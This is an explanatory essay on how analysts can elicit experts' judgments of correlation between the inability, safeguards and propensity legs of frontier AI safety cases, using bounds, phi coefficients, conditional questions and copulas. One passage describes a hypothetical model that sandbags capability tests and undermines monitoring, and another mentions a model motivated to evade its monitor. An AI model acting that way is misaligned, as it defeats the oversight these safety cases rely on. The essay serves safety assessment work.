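# Eliciting expert judgments of correlation between AI safety arguments

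## What does it mean for two safety arguments to be correlated?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators have written them for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models have begun to. Some safety cases offer several arguments for the same conclusion, so that if one is wrong another may still hold. How much the extra arguments are worth depends on how likely they are to be wrong together, and developers seldom have data on that. Analysts can instead collect experts' judgments by a fixed procedure, which is called expert elicitation. Risk analysts have long elicited single probabilities, but Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, found very little guidance on eliciting the dependence between uncertain things.

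### Safety cases and their legs

The British nuclear industry adopted formal safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the best available. It divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The scope specifies the system and its setting, such as a model that anyone with a free account can access while an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The arguments are claims that together imply the objective, and the evidence supports those claims.

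Developers have started to adopt safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Seven weeks later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

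When several separate arguments support the same safety claim, engineers call each one a leg, and each should suffice alone. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England had two legs for a claim about how often its protection software would fail when called on. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, one leg may be a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification and the other a statistical test of the running system. In some cases, both legs use the same evidence and differ only in which team analysed it.

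Safety arguments for frontier AI often have three legs. For the claim that a model will not carry out a serious cyberattack, the inability leg is the argument that the model could not do it even if it tried. The safeguards leg is the argument that something would stop it, such as a monitor, a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) or a person with authority to intervene. The propensity leg is the argument that the model would not try, although it could. Buhl and colleagues, who draw on earlier work by Clymer and colleagues, call the legs inability, control and trustworthiness, while *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses inability, control and alignment. If all three legs are false, the model could carry out the attack and would try to, and nothing would stop it.

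Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to build these arguments after the model is finished, from tests that found no problem, whereas an aircraft maker also argues from design decisions made years before the first flight. The objection also matters for dependence, because three legs that all rest on tests of the same finished model, perhaps run by the same people in the same month, have more ways to be wrong together than legs that draw on different stages of its development.

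### Whose correlation is it?

Once training has ended, a given model either can or cannot carry out the attack in a given setting, so a reviewer who puts the chance at 10% is describing her own information. Bloomfield and Littlewood distinguish a failure rate, which concerns uncertainty in the world, from confidence in a safety claim, which concerns beliefs about the world and has a subjective element that no one can remove. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, go further and attach every probability to one person, "the expert", who might be the regulator making the decision.

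Doubt in a leg is a reviewer's probability that the leg's conclusion is false, and joint doubt is her probability that the conclusions of two or more legs are all false. Two legs are dependent for a reviewer if learning that one is false would change her probability that the other is false. Werner and colleagues include the words "for me" in their definition of independence and describe dependence as a property of an expert's belief about the quantities.

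Two reviewers may then disagree about the correlation even if both reason correctly from what they know. Suppose one knows that a single contractor wrote both the capability tests behind the inability argument and the simulated attacks behind the safeguards argument. If she learned that the capability tests had missed something, she would trust the simulated attacks less. Her colleague has read that two unconnected teams did the work, so the same news would not change his view of the safeguards. If they share this information, their estimates should move closer. Their disagreement also shows the developer that it should document who did the work.

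Doubts about different legs tend to rise together. Bloomfield and Littlewood argue that if the assumption under one leg proves false, that is evidence that the people who built the case do not understand the system well, which is a reason to worry about the other leg's assumptions. Littlewood and Wright give a more specific example. A testing leg depends on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test run passed, and a proof leg depends on the written specification. Someone who doubts the specification will probably doubt the oracle as well.

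AI models add a source of correlation that nuclear software lacks. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could no longer rule out that it could sandbag capability tests (underperform on purpose) or undermine monitoring. If the model had that ability and used it, it could make the inability leg and the safeguards leg false at once. Analysts can build a shared cause of this kind into a joint probability.

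Dependence can also be negative. An engineer who knows the weak points of one leg can design another to avoid them, so that the two are less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood accept that this is possible, but expect the new leg to need more evidence because it must rely on weaker assumptions. They add that safety engineers are justifiably suspicious of the corresponding claim about redundant software.

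### Three things called correlation

The word does duty for three different relations, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Failures in the world can be correlated, and one can measure this by counting how often they occur together. In a 1980s experiment, Knight and Leveson had programmers separately write the same missile-interception program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two similar recent studies, both preprints that have not yet been peer reviewed. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents produce 48 versions of Knight and Leveson's program and found substantial common failures. Nogueira and colleagues ran twelve models on 224 problems and found that a majority vote among five implementations achieved less than half the reliability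 gain expected from independent failures. There is less evidence about safety methods themselves. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability. They concluded, tentatively and on theoretical grounds, that the techniques share many of those conditions.

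A reviewer's doubts about two safety arguments can be correlated even if she is certain that the safeguards they rely on, such as a monitor and a sandbox, fail independently on any given attack. She does not know how skilled the attacks will be, so if she learned that the monitor was inadequate, she would suspect that the attacks were skilled and trust the sandbox less. Failure data inform these doubts, but she still has to judge whether results on coding problems carry over to an autonomous model with a motive to evade its monitor.

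Different reviewers can also make correlated errors. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company gives assessors access to some of the resources that its own researchers use, including source code, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers. This access makes each assessment better informed, but it also means that a mistaken internal document could mislead several evaluators in the same direction. Errors may not cancel even in a large and competitive field. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study by Henrion and Fischhoff, who found that physicists had been overconfident about the accuracy of measured physical constants for more than a century. Replacing human reviewers with AI systems may not help either, since *Builder,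 Defender, Breaker* reports that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it.

Doubts about two safety arguments can be dependent whether or not the reviewers' errors are. If five reviewers all report a low joint doubt, they have not shown that the arguments are independent, since all five may have read the same optimistic summary. Reviewers whose errors are independent may also all report, correctly, that the doubts are strongly dependent.

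### The arithmetic of joint doubt

Write p1 and p2 for a reviewer's doubts in two legs. Joint doubt cannot exceed the smaller of them, because both legs are false only in circumstances where each is. It has a floor too. The probability that at least one leg is false equals p1 + p2 minus the joint doubt, and since no probability exceeds 1, the joint doubt must be at least p1 + p2 − 1. Hence the Fréchet bounds:

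max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ joint doubt ≤ min(p1, p2)

If two arguments each have a doubt of 0.1, their joint doubt lies between 0 and 0.1. If the arguments are independent, the joint doubt is the product, 0.01, which is a tenth of the upper bound. The bounds depend only on the two individual doubts, so a decision-maker can use them even when no one will give a figure for the dependence between the arguments.

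To place a case between the bounds one needs a measure of dependence. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no events. It takes the amount by which the joint doubt exceeds the product and divides it by the two standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no event of probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranged, this gives

joint doubt = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

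With both doubts at 0.1, the square root is 0.09. A phi of 0.3 therefore adds 0.027 to the product, making the joint doubt 0.037, almost four times the 0.01 expected under independence. A reviewer who learned that one leg was false would raise her doubt in the other from 10% to 37% (the conditional probability that the second leg is false given that the first is), even though many people would call a correlation of 0.3 weak.

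The effect grows as the doubts shrink. If the doubt in each argument is 0.01, the joint doubt is 0.0001 under independence but about 0.0031 with the same phi of 0.3, roughly 30 times as much. An unexamined assumption of independence therefore does the most damage in safety cases for catastrophic harm, which aim at very small probabilities.

Phi is also hard to interpret when the two doubts differ. If they are 0.1 and 0.01, the joint doubt can be at most 0.01, so phi can be at most about 0.30. At that maximum, the less doubtful leg can be false only if the other is false too, whereas the same phi between equal doubts means only modest dependence. An analyst therefore learns little from a reviewer's phi of 0.3 unless the reviewer also reports both doubts.

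With three legs, knowing the joint doubt for each pair is not enough to determine the joint doubt for all three. If each leg has a doubt of 0.1, the joint doubt for all three is 0.001 under independence and 0.1 under complete dependence. If every pair has a joint doubt of 0.037, the probability that all three legs are false can still be anything from 0 to 0.037.

Bloomfield and Littlewood worked through a related example for nuclear software. Both legs of their argument support the same claim, so the doubts that matter concern each leg's assumptions, such as that the tests represent real operation. They give each set of assumptions a 10% chance of being false, and allow a further 10% chance that the claim is false even when the assumptions hold, because the evidence is limited. One leg alone then supports at least 81% confidence in the claim. A second leg adds nothing if the two sets of assumptions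 can only be false together. It raises the figure to 85.5% if the chance that both sets are false is 5%, which Bloomfield and Littlewood consider a plausible positive dependence, to 89.1% if that chance is 1%, and to 90% if both can never be false at once.

The 90% ceiling comes from a cautious rule that two sound legs give no more confidence in the claim than one. If the claim were instead certain whenever both legs were sound, confidence under independent assumptions would reach 97.2%, though Bloomfield and Littlewood call that rule perhaps unrealistically optimistic. The value of a second leg therefore depends on how much confidence two sound legs give together, as well as on the joint doubt.

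### When either leg would do, and when both must hold

The legs discussed so far have been alternatives, so the safety claim holds if any one of them is true. OpenAI describes its layered protections similarly, with other layers there to prevent or limit harm if one fails. Dung and Mai show how much the probability of total failure in such an arrangement depends on correlation. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. In the perfectly correlated case, a single technique with a failure probability of 0.01 would be a tenth as likely to fail as all ten together.

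Other parts of a safety case are conjunctive, meaning that every subclaim must hold. Buhl and colleagues' inability argument works like this. It names several dangerous capabilities and claims for each that the model falls short of it, and one false subclaim is enough to sink the conclusion. The doubt in a conjunctive argument is the probability that at least one subclaim is false, p1 + p2 minus the joint doubt, so a larger joint doubt now makes the argument stronger. With two doubts of 0.1:

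| Dependence | Phi | Doubt if either leg would suffice | Doubt if both subclaims are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never false together | −0.11 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.163 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The table holds the doubt about each argument fixed. Evidence of a common flaw would usually raise those doubts too, and then neither structure would necessarily be better off.

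When the true dependence is positive, an analyst who multiplies probabilities as if the arguments were independent will be too cautious about a conjunctive argument and too confident about alternative legs. Going from independence to complete dependence cuts the doubt in the conjunctive argument by about half, but raises the doubt in the alternative legs tenfold.

Real safety cases can contain both kinds of dependence. Suppose the inability leg needs two subclaims to be true, and a reviewer's doubt in each is 0.05. Her doubt in the leg is 0.0975 if the subclaims are independent, and 0.05 if they are either both true or both false, as they might be if both rely on the same test method. But if the safeguards leg also relies on that method, her joint doubt across the two legs goes up. She has to find where each dependence occurs in the argument before she can tell whether it raises or lowers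 her total doubt.

A developer can also simplify the problem by dropping one leg of the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* supports Balesni and colleagues' cautious choice to assume that the model is misaligned and make no argument from its good intentions. The doubt in the propensity leg is then 1, so the joint doubt across all three legs equals the joint doubt in inability and safeguards, and only the dependence between those two remains to be judged.

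Even with alternative legs, additional support does not always increase confidence. In one plausible version of Littlewood and Wright's model, a second leg cut doubt in the claim to a third of its previous level. In other versions, a second leg with entirely favourable evidence left the expert less confident than the first leg alone had. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce that result.

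Analysts can rarely determine the joint doubt from test data. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate that it takes 4,603 failure-free trials to support 99% confidence that one system fails less than once in a thousand demands, and two legs failing together is usually rarer than either failing alone. Each new model is also a new case, in which each leg is true or false only once, so analysts have no long run of similar cases to count. They must rely on what reviewers believe and on how the question is worded.

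## What question should a reviewer be asked?

A reviewer who suspects that two legs of a safety case would fail together can state her belief as a correlation, a probability or a point on a verbal scale. Risk analysts devised most of these formats for continuous quantities, such as costs or rainfall, that people have often measured many times. A leg's conclusion is either true or false and concerns one AI system, so a format that works well for rainfall may fail here.

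### What makes a good question

Werner and colleagues collected the qualities that analysts want in a question, and four of them matter most for safety cases. The question should concern something observable and be easy for the reviewer to understand. Her answers should be coherent, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability. An analyst should also be able to measure her accuracy by checking answers of the same form against known facts.

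Asking experts about quantities that nobody can observe has been disputed since at least 1998, when the statisticians Kadane and Wolfson objected to it. In *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the weight of a star as an example of an unobservable quantity that has a meaning outside the statistical model used to estimate it. Many parameters in social science have no such meaning. A correlation between two claims about a single AI system is more like those parameters, since nobody can observe a correlation in a single case.

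Even the conclusion of a leg is only partly observable. The inability leg, which claims that the model can't carry out the attack, would be disproved if the model did so in a test, but no number of failed attempts would prove it true. The question should therefore name the attack, the setting and the attacker's resources. If it asks only whether the model is dangerous, two reviewers may disagree because they pictured different events.

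The criteria also conflict. An analyst can ensure coherence by telling the reviewer the permitted range before she answers, but Werner and colleagues warn that this can make the question much less intuitive. They conclude that no format meets every criterion.

### Seven formats, asked about height and weight

The table phrases each format as a question about adult men, a standard example in this research. Half the men are taller than the median height, and a man at the 70th percentile is taller than 70% of them. A rank correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, using only the order of their values, and runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's and Kendall's versions are the most common.

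| Format | Question | Answer if unrelated | Conversion to a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | What is the rank correlation between height and weight? | 0 | None needed |
| Verbal scale | How strong is the relationship, from 1 (very strong negative) to 7 (very strong positive)? | 4 | Subtract 4, then divide by 3 |
| Ratio of rank correlations | Weight has a correlation of 0.6 with height. What is its correlation with age, as a multiple of that? | 0 | Multiply 0.6 by the answer |
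| Concordance probability | Pick two men at random. If A weighs less than B, what is the probability that A is also shorter? | 50% | Double the answer, then subtract 1 |
| Conditional quantile | A man's height is at the 70th percentile. At what percentile would you expect his weight? | 50th | (answer − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5) |
| Conditional probability | A man is taller than the median. What is the probability that he is also heavier than the median? | 50% | sin(π(answer − 0.5)) |
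| Joint probability | What is the probability that a man is both taller and heavier than the median? | 25% | sin(π(2 × answer − 0.5)) |

Doubling the concordance probability and subtracting 1 gives Kendall's correlation whatever the distribution of the data, so an answer of 75% gives 0.5. To convert the same answer to the ordinary correlation, which comes out at 0.71, the analyst must also assume that height and weight jointly follow a normal distribution.

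The conditional quantile gives Spearman's correlation if the expected percentile of one quantity is a linear function of the percentile of the other. In an example from *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999), an expert learns that a man's height is at the 70th percentile and expects his weight to be at the 60th. The expected weight is 10 percentile points above the median and the height is 20 above, so the correlation is 0.5. The expert must also understand regression toward the mean, the tendency of men with extreme heights to have less extreme weights. In this example, any answer above the 70th percentile or below the 30th is incoherent.

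The formulas for the conditional and joint probabilities give the ordinary correlation and assume a normal copula, which is a particular rule for combining two separate distributions into a joint one. An answer of 60% to the conditional question means a correlation of 0.31 under that rule and a different correlation under another.

Using the verbal scale means assuming that its phrases are evenly spaced and that every reviewer interprets them the same way, so that a 5 always means 0.33. Werner and colleagues call the translation from words to numbers rather informal, though experts find the scale intuitive.

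Analysts use the ratio of two correlations when one quantity depends on several others and they want to avoid questions with a long list of conditions. Each answer limits the next. For example, if height and age are unrelated, the normal copula holds, and the correlation between weight and height is 0.6, then the correlation between weight and age can be at most 0.8, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.33. Proponents of the method also found that experts often think of the two correlations separately rather than as a ratio.

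### Formats that need a population or a scale

A concordance probability needs a population to draw from. Clemen and Reilly contrast height and weight with the number of frogs in an endangered species and the temperature of their surroundings. There may be only one population of these frogs, so the expert has to imagine two, each with its own size and temperature, and judge whether the cooler one would also be the smaller. They suggest that the method may be less useful for one-time events, such as the extinction of a species. The safety of one model in one deployment is also a one-time event, so a reviewer asked for this probability would have to imagine two independent versions of the model.

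An analyst could use a real population instead, such as every frontier model released in the last three years, but that would change the question. Across those models, the inability and safeguards legs may tend to fail together because some models are much more capable than others. The reviewer already knows roughly how capable this model is, so part of that correlation has nothing to do with her remaining doubt. Yes-or-no outcomes also produce ties. If the inability leg is false for one model in ten, two models picked at random differ on it only 18% of the time, and the other pairs can't be ranked.

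The conditional quantile has a different problem, because a claim that is either true or false has no 70th percentile. An analyst can ask instead about a measured quantity behind each claim. Suppose the share of simulated attacks that get past the monitor turns out to be at the reviewer's 90th percentile, so she had given only a 10% chance to anything higher. The analyst asks her at what percentile she would now expect the model's score on a hacking test to fall. If she says the 70th, the rank correlation is (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. This question does well on two of the criteria, because the developer will measure both quantities and can compare the results with her answers.

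To get from the reviewer's answer to a joint doubt, the analyst still has to decide which test score would make the inability leg false and assume something about how the two quantities behave at their extremes. Questions about the median share this weakness, because a reviewer's view of typical results may reveal little about the rare ones that would make both legs false.

### Why a correlation of 0.3 can mean almost anything

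A reviewer could be asked directly, "What is the correlation between the inability leg being false and the safeguards leg being false?" The answer is a phi coefficient. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues note in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004) that a single number can completely capture the dependence between two events, but not between two continuous quantities. But phi is an awkward choice because its possible range depends on the probabilities of the events.

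They demonstrate this with two events of probability 0.29 and 0.22. Each event can be represented by a column of 1,000 entries, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it did not. One column has 290 ones and the other has 220. Sorting both columns so that the ones line up as far as possible gives a correlation of 0.831, and then reversing one column gives −0.339. No arrangement gives a correlation outside those limits. An analyst who entered a correlation of −1 into the formula for the joint probability would get −0.124, which is impossible.

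For two doubts, where p is the smaller and q the larger, the maximum is

largest possible φ = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

With doubts of 0.01 and 0.1, the largest possible phi is √(0.009/0.099), or about 0.30, so a phi of 0.30 means complete dependence. The table keeps one doubt at 0.1 and shows how the meaning of phi changes with the other.

| Doubt in the other leg | Possible range of phi | If phi is 0.3 and the other leg is false, chance that the first is false |
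|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.11 to 1 | 37% |
| 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.69 | 49% |
| 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.30 | over 99% |
| 0.001 | −0.01 to 0.09 | phi of 0.3 is impossible |

A reviewer who says 0.3 because it sounds like a weak relationship may be claiming, without realising it, that one leg can hardly ever fail alone. If an analyst applied a correlation of 0.3 to every pair of legs, some pairs would be modestly dependent, others would be almost completely dependent, and for some the number would be meaningless.

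The same defect affects the verbal scale and the ratio when an analyst uses them for yes-or-no claims. A 5 on the seven-point scale converts to a correlation of 0.33, which is impossible for two claims with doubts of 0.1 and 0.01. For the ratio, suppose a reviewer's doubt is 0.1 for the inability leg, 0.1 for the safeguards leg and 0.01 for the propensity leg. She gives a phi of 0.6 between inability and safeguards, and says the correlation between inability and propensity is half as strong, or 0.3. Her numbers imply that the inability leg has a 64% chance of being false if the safeguards leg is false, but a chance of over 99% if the propensity leg is false, so the dependence she called half as strong is the stronger one.

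Tajar argues that a satisfactory measure of dependence in binary data should not depend on the separate probabilities of the events. Ferson and colleagues describe one alternative to the phi coefficient, the Frank model, in which every correlation from −1 to 1 is possible. But a correlation in the Frank model means something different from a phi coefficient. For their events of probability 0.29 and 0.22, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint probability of 0.101 if it is a phi coefficient and 0.0695 in the Frank model, against 0.0638 if the events are independent. If the reviewer means a phi coefficient and the analyst uses the Frank model, the calculation could lose most of the dependence she intended.

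### The quarrel over asking directly

Despite this, some of the best-known research on the subject favours asking for the correlation directly. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six methods in two experiments and concluded that asking experts to report a correlation is a reasonable approach. They found that direct estimates were more accurate and less variable than those from the other methods. People also judged the task less difficult, and their answers were not prone to mathematical inconsistency, unlike the answers to some of the other questions.

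Kadane and Wolfson would object on principle to asking reviewers for a correlation, since a correlation is not observable. Gokhale and Press's 1982 study of how to elicit correlations is usually cited against it too, but accounts of the study differ. According to Werner and colleagues, Gokhale and Press concluded that trained statisticians would have difficulty estimating a correlation even from a scatterplot (a graph with one point for each case). Clemen and Reilly cite the same study as evidence that people with statistical training can do this reasonably accurately. Both accounts could be right if the task is difficult but trained people still do it tolerably well. In either case, estimating a correlation from a graph is a different task from estimating one for two claims that have no graph.

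The main question is whether the good record of direct questions on quantities such as stock returns and body measurements carries over to safety claims, and part of it does not. For two continuous quantities, every rank correlation from −1 to 1 is possible, so an expert who estimates a single one cannot contradict herself. But for two claims with doubts of 0.1 and 0.01, any correlation above 0.30 is incoherent. Direct questions therefore lose their advantage in coherence on the claims a safety case relies on.

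The finding on difficulty may carry over only in part. People find it easy to give a correlation when they have seen many examples and know what 0.5 looks like. A safety reviewer may know what a correlation is but have no experience of what 0.5 means for two doubts, where it could indicate moderate dependence or be impossible. The objection from observability is also stronger for a single system. A skeptic could in principle measure the heights and weights of thousands of men and compute the correlation, but a given model in a given deployment supplies only one case.

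### Asking for a probability

For yes-or-no claims, the conditional question does not need medians. The analyst can ask, "Suppose that the safeguards would not stop the attack. What is your probability that the model could carry it out?" If the reviewer considers the legs independent, her answer is her existing doubt in the inability leg. The analyst multiplies her answer by her doubt in the safeguards leg to get the joint doubt, and can then compute phi if needed. This conversion assumes nothing about copulas or normal distributions and requires only that all her numbers refer to the same claims and the same state of knowledge.

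Clemen and Reilly advocate correlations in general, but suggest that conditional questions may be much more straightforward for variables with only a few possible outcomes. Their example is a nuclear reactor whose subsystems either work or fail. An expert would probably judge the chance that the containment vessel fails given the state of each subsystem, using knowledge of how one failure leads to another. A reviewer of a safety case has similar knowledge. She may know, for instance, that the monitor has only faced attacks written by a weaker model. Clemen and Reilly also allow that an expert might not reason causally, and might for convenience give a failure probability for each subsystem and the correlations among them.

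The main practical argument for asking about correlations is that reviewers have fewer numbers to estimate. Fully describing the dependence among ten yes-or-no subclaims takes 1,023 probabilities. The correlation approach takes only 45 correlations and 10 separate doubts, one for each subclaim, because the analyst fills in everything else by assumption. But a safety case with two or three legs is small enough for a reviewer to answer the conditional questions directly.

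For three legs, the analyst asks the reviewer one more question: "Suppose the model could carry out the attack and the safeguards would not stop it. What is your probability that it would try?" If the reviewer's doubt in the inability leg is 0.05, her doubt in the safeguards leg given that the inability leg is false is 0.4, and her answer to the new question is 0.5, her joint doubt is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01. Pairwise correlations alone would not determine this number. The supposition is also easy to picture, since it describes exactly the situation the propensity leg exists to cover.

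The wording of the supposition matters because the reviewer's answer depends on how she imagines learning that the safeguards would fail. If she imagines that the model has just carried out an attack, she has also learned that the inability leg is false, and her answer should be 100%. If she imagines an auditor finding a configuration error, the error itself may raise or lower her opinion of the model's designers. The analyst should ask her to suppose only that the safeguards would fail, and to weight each way this could be true by how likely she thinks it is.

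The direction of the question also affects which answers are coherent. If a reviewer's doubt is 0.01 in the inability leg and 0.1 in the safeguards leg, she can coherently give any doubt from 0 to 100% in the safeguards leg when she supposes that the inability leg is false. When she supposes instead that the safeguards leg is false, her doubt in the inability leg cannot exceed 10%, because the joint doubt cannot exceed 0.01. Starting from the less doubtful leg therefore allows any answer, but she must take seriously something she thinks almost certainly untrue.

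The conditional format has drawbacks. According to Werner and colleagues, experts in comparative studies rated conditional and joint probabilities the hardest to give, and their answers were often incoherent. Most of those experts were judging continuous quantities, where a conditional question also involves medians or percentiles. Experts in a series of European and American nuclear studies became familiar with conditional probabilities, and Werner and colleagues take this as a reason to train people before asking for them.

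A joint question asks for the joint doubt directly: "What is the probability that the model could carry out the attack and that the safeguards would not stop it?" The answer needs no conversion, and it has to lie within the Fréchet bounds. But a reviewer who believes the legs are independent has to multiply her two doubts to find the matching answer, and few people can tell 1% from 4% for an event that has never happened. Werner and colleagues report that experts tend to overestimate the probability that two things are both true.

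Abbas, Budescu and Gu had people choose between gambles with the same prize instead of asking them for joint probabilities in numbers. A reviewer could choose between a gamble that wins if both legs prove false and one that wins if a ticket drawn from 1,000 is among 20 marked ones. The analyst would change the number of marked tickets until the reviewer had no preference. If that happened at 20, her joint doubt would be 2%. The bet would be hypothetical, since it might take years to find out whether both legs were false. It would still be easier to think about than a small percentage, and a useful check on the joint doubt computed from her conditional answers.

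### Asking in both directions

The probability of A given B is easy to mistake for the probability of B given A, an error psychologists call confusion of the inverse. Most people who die in road accidents are adults, but very few adults die in road accidents. The same mistake is harder to notice in safety questions. "If the model could carry out the attack, the safeguards would probably fail" sounds much like "If the safeguards would fail, the model could probably carry out the attack". But safeguards can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's skill, such as a badly configured sandbox, so the second statement may be much less likely to be true.

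Suppose a reviewer's doubt is 0.05 for the inability leg and 0.1 for the safeguards leg, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that the safeguards leg is false if the inability leg is. Her joint doubt is then 0.02, so the chance that the inability leg is false if the safeguards leg is must be 0.02/0.1, or 20%. If the analyst asks only for this second probability and she mistakenly gives the first, the joint doubt comes out as 0.04, twice what she believes. Checking the Fréchet bounds would not catch the error, because they allow any joint doubt up to 0.05.

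An analyst who asks both questions can catch the error, because the joint doubt has to be the same whichever leg comes first:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

Her two answers must therefore have the same ratio as her doubts. Here, the chance that the safeguards leg is false given that the inability leg is false must be twice the chance in the other direction. If she answers 40% to both questions, the two products are 0.02 and 0.04, which differ by a factor of two, the ratio of her doubts. If she swaps the questions and answers 20% and then 40%, the products are 0.01 and 0.04, which differ by a factor of four, the square of that ratio. The size of the mismatch suggests which mistake she made.

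Small mismatches between the two products mean little. Answers of 40% and 25% give 0.02 and 0.025, and people round their probabilities more coarsely than that. A large mismatch may come from something other than confusion. If the reviewer reconsiders and still answers 40% in both directions, her two doubts have to be equal, and she should revise at least one of them. The analyst should take the contradiction back to her rather than average the two products, since an average of 0.03 would hide either error.

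The check fails when the two doubts are equal, but then the two conditional probabilities are also equal, so confusing them does no harm. It also fails if the reviewer works out her second answer from the first. The analyst should therefore separate the two questions with others and compare the products only after the reviewer has answered both.

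## How do a reviewer's answers become a joint probability?

Three legs that are each true or false can turn out in eight ways. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so seven of them determine the eighth. The doubt in each leg, the joint doubt in each pair and the joint doubt in all three also make seven numbers, and they carry the same information. A reviewer who has given her doubt in each leg and answered a conditional question about each pair has supplied all of these except the joint doubt in all three.

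A safety case with three alternative legs fails only if all three are false, so the safety claim depends on the probability of that happening. A reviewer's pairwise answers only give a range for this probability. If she gives each leg a 0.05 probability of being false, and each pair a 0.01 probability of both being false, the probability that all three are false can be anywhere from 0 to 0.01.

With three legs, one further conditional question supplies the missing number, but with many claims there are too many questions for a reviewer to answer. *Optimal Sequential Exploration* (Bickel and Smith, 2006) describes an oil company choosing the order in which to drill six sites. A full description needed 63 probabilities, some of them conditional on the results at five other wells. The company's experts found that too difficult, but they were comfortable judging pairs of wells. They gave 6 single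 probabilities and 15 pairwise ones, and the analysts filled in the other 42 numbers by rule. A safety case with several subclaims under each leg would leave a similar gap.

### Filling in what nobody asked

Bickel and Smith used a minimum-information rule. Of all the joint distributions that match the experts' answers, it selects the one closest to independence. The distance is the sum, over every combination of outcomes, of

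π × ln(π / π₀)

where π is the combination's probability in the candidate distribution and π₀ is its probability if the events were independent. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In a simulation study, Bickel and Smith found the rule accurate for the kinds of distribution they expected to meet in practice. For the three legs above, it gives a joint doubt of about 0.0042.

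They call the rule conservative because it avoids overstating how much we can learn about one well from another. That is sensible for an oil company, but for alternative legs of a safety argument, leaning toward independence is usually incautious because it tends to make the safety claim look stronger.

An analyst can also consider every distribution that fits the expert's answers instead of picking one. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (2013) treats each answer as a constraint on the unknown joint distribution and computes the resulting bounds. It then draws thousands of distributions at random from those that satisfy the constraints, treating all of them as equally likely. For the three legs, the bounds are 0 and 0.01 and the draws average 0.005. The average depends on the assumption of equal likelihood, which the expert may not share, while the bounds depend only on her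 answers.

### What a copula adds

A copula works with percentiles in place of the original quantities. If u and v are two percentiles, C(u, v) is the probability that the first quantity falls at or below its percentile u and the second at or below its percentile v. For independent quantities, C(u, v) is simply u times v. In 1959 Sklar proved that every joint distribution F can be written as

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

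where F₁ and F₂ are the separate distributions of the two quantities. The converse also holds, so any copula joined to any two separate distributions gives a valid joint distribution. An analyst can therefore ask about each quantity alone and about the dependence afterwards, without fear that the pieces will not fit.

If two quantities are continuous, only one copula matches their joint distribution, but for two yes-or-no claims infinitely many do. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, shows that two yes-or-no variables determine the copula at only one point that matters. If a reviewer's doubt in each leg is 0.1 and her joint doubt is 0.037, that point is C(0.9, 0.9) = 0.837, her probability that neither leg is false. An analyst can adjust the parameters of almost any standard copula family until it passes through that point, and each family will then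 give the same four probabilities. *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026) makes the same observation about discrete variables in general. Once a reviewer has given her doubt in each leg and her joint doubt, naming a copula family in the report adds no information.

Geenens prefers to measure the dependence between two such claims by their odds ratio. This is the probability that both are false times the probability that both are true, divided by the probability that only the first is false times the probability that only the second is false. In the example it is (0.037 × 0.837) / (0.063 × 0.063), or about 7.8. Unlike the phi coefficient, the odds ratio does not depend on the separate doubts, which is useful when a reviewer revises one of them. Suppose new evidence lowers her doubt in one leg from 0.1 to 0.01 but gives her no reason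 to think the connection between the legs has changed. Keeping the odds ratio at 7.8 gives a joint doubt of 0.0045. Keeping phi at 0.3 would give almost 0.01, close to complete dependence.

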